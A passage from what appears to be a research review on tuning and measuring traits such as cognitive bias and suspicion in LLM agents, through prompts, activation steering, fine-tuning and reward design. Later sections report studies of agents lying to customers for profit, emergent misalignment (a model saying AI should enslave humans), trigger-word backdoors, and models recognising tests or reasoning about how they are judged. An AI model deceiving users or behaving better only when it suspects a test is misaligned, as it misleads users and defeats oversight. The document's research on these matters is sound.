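| Authority | Milgram's obedience study | Whether to believe a claim by an expert or institution, such as that the Earth is flat |
| Authority | Stanford prison study | How to treat prisoners, students or employees who refuse to comply |
| Bandwagon | Asch's line study | Whether to accept a claim that everyone else in the room accepts |
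| Bandwagon | Hotel towel study | Whether to reuse towels when 75% of guests do |
| Confirmation | Wason's card task | Which cards to turn over to test a rule |
| Confirmation | Biased information study | How to use articles that do or don't support a belief about the death penalty |
| Framing | Asian disease study | Whether to prefer a programme that saves 200 of 600 people or one that lets 400 die |
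| Framing | Insurance study | Whether to prefer car insurance as protection or its absence as a risk |

These versions keep the themes of the originals more than their methods. Milgram's participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks, whereas the agent rates how much it agrees with a claim, across 75 combinations of claim and authority. In the original disease problem, people chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, but in CoBRA's example the two programmes have the same outcome, so the agent can only prefer one description to the other.

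CoBRA can adjust an agent through its prompt, its activations or its weights. The prompt tells the model to pretend it has a bias at a given level, such as 35% authority bias. It defines the scale as running from 0%, never trusting authority figures, to 100%, always trusting them, in steps of 5%. A prompt such as "paranoia 7 of 10" leaves both ends of the scale undefined.

Activation steering alters a model's behaviour by changing its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. Liu and colleagues ran the same scenarios with a prompt asking for the bias, a prompt asking for its opposite, and no extra prompt. They subtracted the neutral activations from the biased ones, and the opposite ones from the neutral ones, then looked for the direction that best captured these differences. They included the neutral case because a model may refuse an instruction to trust authority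 blindly, and a comparison without it could find the direction for refusal instead of the bias.

The program then adds a multiple of this direction to the activations in the 15 layers of the network where it best separates biased from unbiased contexts. In the simpler version, the push is always the same:

h′ = h + kv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and k is the strength that the researcher chooses. In the other version, the push depends on how much of the activation already lies along v, whichever way it points:

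h′ = h + k|⟨h, v⟩|v

If v has length 1 and k is 2, the program adds 0.2 along v to an activation whose component along v is 0.1, and 6 to one whose component is 3. It therefore changes the model's activations mainly where the text relates to the bias.

To adjust the weights, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the model, meaning that they trained them further on chosen examples. One copy learned from biased answers and the other from answers that resisted the bias. The program adds a multiple of the difference between the two sets of weights to the original ones:

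W′ = W + k(W₊ − W₋)

Steering and fine-tuning both require access to the model's internals, so a researcher who uses a company's closed model has only the prompt.

The next table gives averages for the four open models over all eight experiments. A rank correlation of 1 means a higher setting always produced more bias. The last two columns give the average change in bias from one setting to the next and how much that change varied between neighbouring steps.

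| Method | Range achieved | Rank correlation | Average step | Change in step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descriptions | Below 0.26 | Mostly below 0.7 | 0.02 | Not given |
| Numerical prompt | 2.57 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Steering, constant push | 2.10 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Steering, variable push | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.86 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Plain descriptions produced small steps only because they hardly changed the agents. The numerical prompt changed the agents most, but least evenly. Its step sizes varied by more than the average step, so one 5% increase might change an agent a lot and the next not at all. Control was weakest on Wason's card task, which measures how an agent tests its beliefs. The rank correlation there was between 0.43 and 0.75, depending on the method, and differed greatly between models. The numerical prompt did better on closed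 models, for which Liu and colleagues report results only on authority bias. Claude Sonnet 4 covered 3 of the 4 points in almost perfect order.

An agent might reach its target only on the questions used for tuning. Liu and colleagues therefore tuned agents on one experiment for each bias and tested them on the other. The four models then answered more alike than they did with no control or when simply told to have the bias completely. In a test with ten personas, settings that increased framing bias in the insurance questions also increased it in the disease questions, with rank correlations above 0.96. Changing the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 made almost no difference in the one model and experiment they tried. These results are good evidence that a setting carries over between similar multiple-choice tests.

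Liu and colleagues also tried a task without set answers. They steered agents through their activations to five levels of the bandwagon effect. The agents read a feed containing up to 15 negative posts and then wrote a post of their own. The higher the level, the more the negative posts affected what the agents wrote. Agents whose prompts gave them "no", "little", "some" or "much" bandwagon effect didn't differ in any consistent order. But only the first group was steered, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the loop from that of steering.

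CoBRA has no index for paranoia, and building one would bring back the identifiability problem. A loop that adjusted the payment agent until it checked 73% of the time could produce either the suspicious agent or the habitual checker. Distinguishing them would require a second target, such as the checking rate when nothing is at stake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own index, which doesn't show whether a higher authority score reflects stronger acceptance of a role or more deference to instructions.

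### Profiles and economic parameters

A loss aversion of 2.25 means the same thing in any experiment, unlike a score of 2.6 on the Cognitive Bias Index, which has no meaning outside the index's own questions. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma estimated parameters like loss aversion in eight experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yee and Koh give a longer account of what appear to be the same experiments.

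Each agent had one of six profiles. The rational profile described an analytical investor who uses expected values and revises beliefs by Bayes' rule. The others described investors who find losses painful, trust their own ability to spot patterns, value the wisdom of the crowd, judge companies by their resemblance to successful ones, or expect trends to continue. The profiles contained no instructions about which choices to make. Each combination of profile, experiment and model had 100 agents, so the analysis covers 19,200 pairs of agents and scenarios. The published total of 24,000 includes a fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers excluded because their software couldn't read many of its answers.

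Yee and Sharma conclude that LLMs are less biased than people on most measures, partly because the models' baseline loss aversion was below the human benchmark of 2.25. The baseline values are weak evidence that LLMs are naturally more rational than people, because they come from agents with the rational profile, as Yee and Koh make clear. An agent with a prompt about expected values should show little loss aversion, and the values don't measure how the models would behave without any profile.

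The biased profiles did change behaviour considerably. The table shows loss aversion and the herding rate (how often an agent follows the crowd), which is about 70% in people.

| Model | Loss aversion, rational profile | Loss aversion, loss-averse profile | Herding, rational profile | Herding, herding-prone profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 2.85 | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.12 | 3.00 | 58% | 90% |
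| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.60 | 78% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.46 | 2.10 | 54% | 71% |

The same loss-averse profile produced loss aversion values between 2.10 and 3.00, depending on the model. The study's best-known results, a loss aversion of 3.0 and a herding rate of 90%, both come from GPT-4o-mini, the most responsive model on these two measures.

Other parameters responded less well. Human investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. The ratio that measures this is about 1.6 in people, and profiles raised it in agents only from 0.06 to 0.21. The overconfident profile moved agents further from human behavior. When people give a range they are 80% sure contains the right answer, it does so about 65% of the time. Agents' ranges already did so less than 50% of the time with the rational profile, and the overconfident profile lowered this to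 30%.

Yee and Koh class four parameters as strongly validated: loss aversion, herding, the expectation that trends will continue, and anchoring, which is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Their definition requires a value within 20% of the human one, but their reported values for these four are 29% to 56% above it. A milder profile might come closer, but they report no intermediate strengths. Their results therefore locate the two ends of a scale but don't show whether a developer could set a value in between.

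The loss-averse profile raised anchoring from 0.61 to 0.67, although none of the six profiles was about anchoring, so a text aimed at one parameter can move another. Yee and Koh argue that the profiles do more than produce a general stereotype of a biased investor. Their evidence is that loss aversion in gambles correlated at 0.42 with the tendency to hold on to shares that have lost value, as theory predicts, and hardly at all with herding. But they calculated these correlations over all models and profiles together, so part of the 0.42 may exist because the loss-averse profile raised both measures.

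### A number kept outside the model

A developer can also keep the parameter in ordinary code. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a program kept a trust value for a simulated customer, which was always played by an LLM agent. The study tested whether eighteen models, each acting as a customer-service agent, would lie about what the customer was owed when the company would profit. For example, an agent that knew a customer was entitled to a refund might invent a policy about opened packages.

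The customer starts with high, medium or low trust. The largest losses of trust in the results are 0.85, 0.50 and 0.20, which suggests that these were the starting values and that trust can't fall below zero. The program doesn't show the number to the customer model, but uses it to determine the customer's behavioural profile, including how inclined the customer is to verify what the service agent says. Trust doesn't affect the customer's ability to check, because at every level the customer can look up the policy and its own record, with the same limit on lookups.

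After each conversation, the program updates the trust value by a fixed rule. Trust falls most when the customer catches a lie. It recovers gradually after honest conversations and when the service agent discloses what the customer is owed. The value carries over through 14 consecutive cases, so past lies keep affecting the customer even if the model would have given them little weight when reading the history.

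The trust value had a large effect on detection. Among the 11 models that lied often enough for a comparison, the customer caught 72% of lies at low trust and 32% at high trust when the service agents had only an incentive to lie. When the agents had instructions to lie, it caught 95% at low trust and 57% at high trust. The customer's trust hardly affected how often the agents lied. These results confirm that the trust setting works, but they aren't new evidence about trust itself, because the designers made the customer check less when it trusts more. The study includes a warning against reading the results as estimates of how human trust behaves.

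A trust value of 0.2 can't be treated as a threat prior of 0.8, because nothing ties it to the actual probability of a lie. A program could instead store that probability and update it by Bayes' rule after every round. But if the program then turned the probability into a sentence such as "you are wary of this partner", the sentence's effect would be as uncertain as that of any other persona prompt. The developer could remove this uncertainty by having the program calculate a checking rate and order checks at random at that rate. The agent would then check at the intended rate, but the program would decide when to check and the LLM would only carry out the checks.

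### Treatments and findings

Researchers learn little from finding that an agent is biased if they told it to be. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection after reviewing 42 studies that simulate groups of people with LLM agents. PIMMUR stands for six requirements for such studies. One of them, minimal control, is that a prompt should contain only what the agents need to take part. An instruction violates this requirement if the simulation would run without the instruction but the result might disappear.

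Zhou and colleagues reran a simulation of how fake news spreads. The original prompt told agents that people often have confirmation bias and that they should show it too. With this instruction, 56% of the agents ended up believing the news. Without it, 33% did, and agents often asked for independent verification before accepting a claim. The gap remained when the researchers changed a few words in each prompt. Much of the reported bias therefore came from agents following the prompt. A researcher who writes "you are very suspicious" in a prompt and then reports the agents' distrust of one another as a finding makes the same mistake.

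One reply is that the parameter is a treatment, like the dose in a drug trial. Yee and Koh choose its value and study the effects, so the value itself is not a finding. Liu and colleagues also want researchers to treat CoBRA's settings as experimental parameters, preregister them where possible, and vary and report them openly. Otherwise, someone could adjust the settings until the simulation produced the result they wanted.

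On this view, the payment agent's suspicion is an input. The findings might be how many fraudulent payments it stops, how many honest suppliers it keeps waiting, or whether other agents start to check more because of it. Zhou and colleagues could accept much of this. They see value in simple simulations that isolate a mechanism, and they apply their principles when researchers claim to have learned something about human societies. They require agents to have varied personalities, and object only when researchers choose those personalities to produce the result.

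The reply is weaker when the outcome is close to the instruction. If an agent strongly set to follow the crowd reads 15 gloomy posts and writes another, it has done little more than comply. A model may also recognise the experiment. Zhou and colleagues showed five LLMs the instructions from 34 of the studies, and the models correctly identified the purpose in 47.6% of cases. CoBRA's numerical prompt names the bias, and CoBRA takes its questions from famous psychology experiments, so a model may be repeating what it has read about their results.

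The comparison with a drug also assumes that the researcher knows which parameters the prompt changes. The sentence "You are very suspicious" could raise the threat prior, add a habit of checking and make choices less consistent, all at once. Comparing agents with and without this sentence in their prompt will show its effect, but to attribute that effect to suspicion, a researcher has to estimate the three parameters separately.

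## How can training create or shift such a trait?

A persona prompt affects an agent only while it is in the agent's context. Training changes the model's weights, so a trait it produces can remain after the prompt changes. Developers may train a trait deliberately, but traits can also appear as by-products of training for something else.

### Examples, preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning makes the responses in a set of chosen examples more probable. If every example shows a payment agent verifying a change of bank details, the trained agent should verify such changes more often. But the agent in the examples could be verifying because of a high threat prior (p) or a habit of checking (b), so the developer can't tell from the data which one will rise.

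In preference training, the developer supplies pairs of responses and marks the better one, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, used this method to weaken models' habit of making many calls to a Python interpreter when solving maths problems. They paired correct solutions that made few or no calls with solutions that made many, and marked the former as better. One model then made 83% fewer calls and another 23% fewer, and both became slightly more accurate.

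In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a program scores the result, and training makes the actions from high-scoring runs more likely. Nobody shows the model when to check, so its checking habit depends on what the score includes.

### Training a model on suspicious choices

Milano and Marocco trained models to be suspicious. They had an LLM write 1,000 everyday situations from 20 areas of life, each with two healthy responses and two suspicious ones. The suspicious responses reflected diagnostic criteria for paranoid personality disorder, such as doubting people's loyalty or reading hidden meanings into events. In one situation, a neighbour looks at your house, and the suspicious response is to decide they are monitoring you and close the blinds.

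The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct to pick a suspicious response. The models output only its number, from 1 to 4, so they never practised writing suspicious text. Other copies learned to pick healthy responses, or to pick depressive ones from a similar dataset.

The models then had to interpret ambiguous events, such as people talking quietly nearby. The suspicious Llama-3 gave threatening interpretations an average probability of 89%, compared with 18% for the healthy copy, which makes the odds about 37 times as high. But the healthy copy had been trained in the opposite direction, so the gap doesn't show how far the suspicious training moved Llama-3 from its original state.

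The score is also calculated only from the probabilities of the permitted answers. A model would still score 89% if it gave the threatening answer a probability of 0.89%, the harmless answer 0.11% and a refusal 99%. Milano and Marocco chose this method to get around refusals, but an agent doing a task can refuse or write something else.

The models also took questionnaires designed for people. The table shows the average probability that copies of Qwen-2.5 assigned to answers indicating paranoia or depression.

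| Responses the copy learned to pick | Paranoia questionnaire | Depression questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 15% | 13% |
| Suspicious | 92% | 23% |
| Depressive | 26% | 88% |
| Negative, without diagnostic criteria | 66% | 82% |
| Random | 36% | 32% |

The suspicious copy's depression score stayed low, so the copy had not simply become gloomy. But training on generally negative responses also raised the paranoia score, from 15% to 66%, about two thirds of the rise that suspicious training produced. A researcher who used only the paranoia questionnaire could easily mistake general negativity for a threat prior.

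Milano and Marocco also had the models complete sentences such as "People are". They compared the suspicious and healthy copies by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models assign identical probabilities to each possible next word. It averaged 0.83 for Llama-3 and 1.44 for Qwen-2.5 on these sentences, but only 0.22 and 0.36 on factual ones such as "The capital of France is". The reported effect sizes are very large, at 2.05 and 1.57 standard deviations (Cohen's d). However, they are based on only ten prompts of each kind, and the 95% confidence interval for Qwen-2.5's average of 1.44 runs from 0.75 to 2.13.

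Milano and Marocco interpret these results as a change in the models' priors, but they measured only output probabilities and acknowledge that they did not examine the models' internal representations. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models learned to prefer whichever answer sounds suspicious. The questionnaire and the ambiguous events can't rule this out because they resemble the training data in subject and format.

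The study did not test the models on agent tasks. They had no tools, no partner whose record they could learn from, and no penalty for being wrong. It is unknown whether the suspicious copies would check more invoices, or stay suspicious after ten honest rounds. Both models are also small and now old, and another LLM generated the training data, which clinicians did not review.

### A reward that leaves out the cost of checking

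Over-checking can arise without anyone training for it. Suppose a developer trains the payment agent by reinforcement learning and deducts 10 points whenever it pays on a false message, but nothing for a check. The score ignores the 1 unit of time and money that each check takes, so checking improves the expected score whenever p, the probability that a message is false, is above zero. At p = 0.001, a check saves 0.01 points on average and wastes almost a whole unit.

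An agent trained in this way acts as if b were equal to c. In the checking model, this turns the baseline agent into the habitual checker. Its checking rate rises from 27% to 73%, although its suspicion hasn't changed. If training also makes its choices more consistent, the rate approaches 100%.

This is a deduction from a simple model, but Zeng and colleagues derive almost the same condition for tool use and have evidence for it. In their version, calling a tool pays if

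ΔP > (λ/R) × ΔC

Here ΔP is the increase in the chance of a correct answer from making the call, R is the reward for a correct answer, ΔC is the extra cost of the call, and λ is the weight the reward gives that cost. When λ is 0, a call increases the expected reward even if it raises the chance of a correct answer by only one in ten thousand.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with a reward for correct answers only. During training, the 7B model went from 2.2 rounds of Python calls per problem to 6.8. Some of these calls could have been useful, since the model also became much better at maths. So the researchers continued training with a second reward, which gave 1 point for a correct answer, minus 0.05 per call, and took away 1 point for a wrong answer. Under this reward, a model that is right 90% of the time without a tool should make its first call only if that raises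 its accuracy above about 92.3%.

On simple problems, training with the deduction cut the model's calls from 2.2 to 0.3 while accuracy stayed at 92%, so nearly all the dropped calls had been unnecessary. On one set of competition problems, calls fell from 4.5 to 2.3 and accuracy fell from 40% to 36%, so some of the dropped calls may have helped. On another set, calls fell from 8.6 to 2.5 with no loss of accuracy.

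Zeng and colleagues also attribute excess calls to models underestimating what they know. In the checking model, this corresponds to a p that is too high, except that the agent doubts its own answer rather than another party. Their evidence covers only Python calls in maths, so applying it to an agent that checks on colleagues is an inference.

Other developers report similar problems with search. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning, describes agents that searched far more than a question required, without becoming more accurate, when the reward did not include efficiency. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned to react to irrelevant cues. After training with cues associated with search, their rate of needless searches on maths problems rose by up to 39.2%. A reward for using tools only when necessary eliminated the effect. Neither p nor b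 describes such an agent well, because a cue in the text triggers the search.

*VeriCUA* (2026) deals with the same gap in the reward for a model that judges whether a computer-using agent has done its task. The judge can investigate before giving its verdict, but a reward for correctness alone does not distinguish an investigated verdict from a direct one. The developers added a term for whether the judge investigated, so that it would learn to stop once it had enough evidence.

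A deduction can also be too large. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may stop a model from trying tools at all, so it never discovers when they help. The checking model suggests that training on too few false messages can also cause under-checking. If only 1% of training messages are false and each check deducts 1 point, an agent with L = 10 does best by never checking. If it keeps that habit in an inbox where 15% of messages are false, it will have a negative b or a p that is much too low.

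Reinforcement learning may produce a fixed checking routine even when the reward penalises checking by the right amount. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied agents that could look up a fact before answering or test part of their code before committing to a solution. Each step lowered the agent's score. They report that ordinary reinforcement learning did not make agents adapt their checking to the situation. One reason they give is that a model trained for long on factual questions is more likely to memorise the facts than to learn how reliable its own answers are. Such an agent could check as often as it should on average and still check the wrong cases.

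### Learning to expect a test

Reinforcement learning can also make models say more often that they may be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which such statements increased during reinforcement learning, including a large rise after training that aimed only to improve capability. That training did not target scheming, so training about deception can't explain the rise.

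The same source summarises a study of OLMo-3, an open model that researchers can examine at each stage of training. The model almost never mentioned tests during its initial training on text. Supervised fine-tuning made such remarks much more common, preference training suppressed them, and reinforcement learning brought them back. In a related study, extending only the reinforcement learning stage roughly doubled them.

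*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning in OpenAI's o3 model family and reports more metagaming at the late stage. Metagaming is reasoning about how a task will be judged or overseen instead of about the task itself.

These studies mostly count what models write in their reasoning, which isn't the same as what affects their behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites models that scored better on safety tests after training on documents about how evaluations work, yet never mentioned that they were being tested. A rise in stated awareness may therefore reflect more suspicion, more readiness to express it, or both.

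During reinforcement learning, every task is a graded exercise, so a model that comes to expect grading has learned something true about its training. The expectation becomes paranoia only if the model carries it over to real work. To detect this, a researcher would need to measure how often the model mistakes real tasks for tests at each stage of training.

An agent that suspects a colleague of fraud checks the invoice, whereas one that suspects it is being tested may behave better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert rule-breaking. Part of an apparent improvement after safety training may therefore come from models recognising the test.

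### From a narrow task to a broad character

If a developer trains an agent to distrust changes to bank details, the agent might also become suspicious of delivery dates, customers or its own developer. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but researchers have studied how harmful behaviour spreads from a narrow task.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. On a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

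Training on the same flawed code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the spread depends on the intention the examples imply. For the payment agent, examples that present a second confirmation as company policy might produce a narrower habit than examples in which the agent accuses colleagues of fraud, even if both sets contain the same checks. This extrapolates from their result to a trait they didn't study.

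When the researchers tracked a smaller model through training, its misalignment continued to rise along with its skill at the coding task. They found no simple stopping point that would keep the skill without the misalignment, so stopping training early doesn't look like a solution.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between how strongly a model learns a behaviour and how far it spreads. They trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively, and compared how often each model did so in the subject it was trained on and in others. After they transformed the rates with a standard statistical function, the points fell close to a line:

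z(other subject) = α + β′ × z(trained subject)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β′ is unrelated to choice consistency. For models trained on medical questions and tested on do-it-yourself questions, updating only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and updating only the last three gave 0.37. With an invented α of −0.5 for both, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 55% of the time with the steeper slope and 45% with the shallower one. If the model gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time, the do-it-yourself rate would be 31% with either slope, so the choice of layers matters once the model has learned the behaviour well.

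Changing the usual training settings mostly moved models along the same line, so doing so reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were better for flattery (median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) than for unsafe advice (0.67). Flattery spread almost completely to other subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained. It isn't known whether suspicion would spread like flattery or more like unsafe advice.

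The spread also depends on the question. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the original model's internal activity on each test question with its activity on the training data. The further a question was from the training data by this measure, the less harmful the trained model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and datasets. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping the same content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

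*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Li et al., 2026) attributes the spread of misalignment to persona features the model had before fine-tuning, and rejects the idea that the model has simply acquired an evil persona. If suspicion also weakens with distance from the training data, a payment agent trained on fraudulent invoices could have a high threat prior for invoices and an ordinary one for everything else.

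Most of these experiments use concentrated, artificial data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the objection that such narrow training is an unrealistic substitute for full training, in which harmless data would dilute the effect. It also mentions unexpected changes after training on apparently harmless material, such as outdated bird names. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, models became misaligned after training on number sequences written by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Developers therefore can't rule out side effects just by reading the training examples.

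### Training compared with prompting

Milano and Marocco argue that training produces a more persistent trait than a prompt. When they told the original Qwen-2.5 to act paranoid, it broke character to say that it was an AI and to recommend professional help. The fine-tuned model simply answered that its boss was giving it the silent treatment and that friends were spreading rumours. They give examples of this contrast but don't report how often each behaviour occurred, and they leave open how long the trait lasts and whether further training could remove it.

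A trait that lasts in a model's weights can still appear only under certain conditions. Betley and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. Testing such a model without that word would miss the trait.

A prompt can have a broader effect than training. Li and colleagues compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models given a prompt to act evil. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average harmfulness of their answers was 28 after training and 50 with the prompt. The trained models' answers became less harmful with distance from the training data, but the prompted models' answers showed no such consistent pattern. A developer who wants a payment agent to be wary of everything might therefore do better with a prompt, if the model follows it.

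Prompts are quicker to change and easier to undo than training, but training can give finer control. For example, CoBRA's fine-tuning mode produced more even steps than its numerical prompt. Reinforcement learning also lets the developer express the penalty for a check in the same units as the penalty for a mistake.

The two methods can also work together. Ding and colleagues estimated the relevant probabilities separately, such as the chance that the model would answer correctly without looking anything up, and put them in the prompt. They report that this improved the agents' decisions without further training, and that reinforcement learning worked better with the estimates in the prompt than without them. For the payment agent, a program could estimate the probability that a message is false and supply it as p, while training with a realistic cost per check would shape how the agent uses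 it. If the agent still checked too much, the developer could compare the supplied p with the true rate of fraud to see whether a poor estimate was the cause.

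## How are the parameters estimated from an agent's choices?

Researchers estimate an agent's parameters by finding the values that make its observed choices most probable. This requires a task in which the parameters affect behaviour. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) separates a model of the task, a model of the agent, and a model of how the agent's hidden decisions become visible actions. For the payment agent, the task could be a series of messages about bank details, each with a stated loss from paying on a false message (L) and a stated cost of checking (c). The earlier checking model, P(check) = logistic(β(pL − c + b)), can describe the agent, where β allows for choices that depart from the modelled values. Each run starts with a fresh context, so nothing carries over from one decision to the next.

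### The likelihood of a sequence of checks

Let y be 1 if the agent checks in a given decision and 0 if it doesn't, and let P be the model's probability of a check in that decision. The likelihood of a whole sequence is

Likelihood(p, b, β) = ∏ Pᵢ^yᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ)

The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to what the agent did. In practice, researchers add the logarithms of these probabilities, because the product of hundreds of them is too small to handle easily. If the agent can learn during a run, each probability also depends on what has happened so far.

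The table uses the formula to compare the suspicious agent (p = 0.15, b = 0) with the habitual checker (p = 0.05, b = 1) on four decisions. Both have β = 2.

| What the agent did | Probability for the suspicious agent | Probability for the habitual checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checked at L = 10, c = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Didn't check at L = 0, c = 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Didn't check at L = 0, c = 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
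| Didn't check at L = 10, c = 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood of all four | 0.41 | 0.13 |

These choices are about three times as probable under the suspicious agent's values as under the habitual checker's, entirely because of the two decisions with nothing at stake. Four decisions are still weak evidence, since a habitual checker would make this exact sequence of choices 13% of the time.

Maximum likelihood estimation searches through all possible values instead of comparing two candidates. A computer normally does the search, but a simple design can be solved by hand because the log odds of a check, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal β(pL − c + b). Suppose a tester runs an unfamiliar agent 100 times in each of three settings.

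| L | c | Checks in 100 runs | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 73 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 27 | −1 |
| 10 | 2 | 27 | −1 |

Raising the cost by 1 lowers the log odds by β, so β is 2. Removing the stakes lowers them by 10βp, which is also 2, so p is 0.1. With nothing at stake, the log odds are β(b − 1) = −1, so b is 0.5. The agent therefore has some suspicion and some habit of checking.

With 100 runs per setting, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.07 to 0.14 for p and 0.15 to 0.75 for b. With only 10 runs per setting and similar rates, the tester couldn't rule out that b is 0. These figures assume the runs are independent.

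The tester needs a fourth setting to find out whether the model is wrong, because three parameters can match almost any three rates. At L = 20 and c = 1, the estimates predict a checking rate of 95%. If the agent checked only 70% of the time, the tester would need another model, perhaps one in which the agent hardly distinguishes between large losses.

Researchers often use a hierarchical Bayesian model when they have many agents but few decisions from each. The model assumes that the agents' parameters come from a common distribution, and it estimates this distribution along with each agent's own values. Suppose a few runs suggest that one agent's b is 1.5, with a standard error of 0.44, while b averages 0.5 across agents, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Weighting the two values by their precision gives 0.67, which is closer to the group average because the agent's standard error is larger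 than the standard deviation across agents. Pulling estimates toward the average helps if the agents are similar, but it can hide an unusual agent.

### Choosing between models

A tester who didn't consider that the agent might have a habit of checking would fit the same 300 decisions without b. The best estimate of p would then be 0.15 instead of 0.1, so the agent would seem 50% more suspicious than it is.

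Researchers therefore fit rival models and compare them with a score that penalises extra parameters. One such score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

Here k is the number of parameters and n the number of decisions, and a lower score is better. Adding b to the model improves the likelihood term by 6.6 and adds a penalty of ln(300), or 5.7, so the model with a habit scores slightly better. With 10 runs per setting and the same rates, the improvement would be only about 0.7 and the penalty 3.4. The tester would then choose the model without a habit and overestimate the agent's suspicion.

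The model that fits best overall may not fit every agent best. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) fitted several models to people and LLM agents making decisions in pairs. A model that includes concern for the other party had the lowest BIC for 68% of the 764 people but only 53% of the agents, so its parameters would be a questionable summary of nearly half the agents. The released human data stored the likelihoods of the two alternative models in different formats, and recalculating them all in one format lowered the best-fitting model's share among people from 90% to 68%.

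### Recovering known values

Even the right model is of little use if its parameters can't be estimated from choices in the task. Parameter recovery tests whether they can. As *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes it, researchers estimate parameters from real responses, simulate new responses from those estimates, fit the model to the simulated responses, and compare the two sets of estimates. For the payment agent, a tester could simulate agents with invented parameter values before running the real one. If the design varied only the stakes, this test would show that it couldn't separate p, b and β.

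Good recovery shows that the method would find the parameters if the model were right. It doesn't show that the model is right, because the model generated the simulated data. Even with simulated data, recovery can fail, as it did for the expectation of volatility in Reed and colleagues' study of paranoia.

*BioLLMAgent* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better recovery for a system that combines an explicit learning model with an LLM. The system simulates people, including drug users, in the Iowa Gambling Task, where players pick 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay more at first but lose money over time, and the other two pay less but come out ahead.

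The learning model updates its estimates for a deck after each pick. It has separate learning rates for gains and losses, and a forgetting rate. Two decision weights set how much it favours decks that win often and how much it tends to repeat recent picks. Separately, an LLM with a persona prompt plays the whole task, and a program averages its choice probabilities into one fixed set of preferences. The system then combines the two:

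U = (1 − ω) × U(learning model) + ω × U(LLM)

U is the value of picking a particular deck, and ω, the LLM's share, is 0.25. The researchers used data from 350 people in six datasets and report parameter recovery for three of the groups: amphetamine users, heroin users and healthy people. The table shows the correlations between true and recovered values.

| Parameter | Range over the three groups | Average |
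|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for gains | 0.62–0.71 | 0.68 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.68–0.70 | 0.69 |
| Forgetting rate | 0.66–0.75 | 0.71 |
| Weight on frequent wins | 0.84–0.91 | 0.87 |
| Weight on repeating picks | 0.91–0.94 | 0.92 |

Estimation recovers the decision weights well, with every correlation between true and recovered values above 0.84. It recovers the learning parameters only moderately well, with correlations above 0.61. At a correlation of 0.68, the recovered values account for less than half of the variation in the true ones, which may be enough for comparing large groups but is poor for describing individuals.

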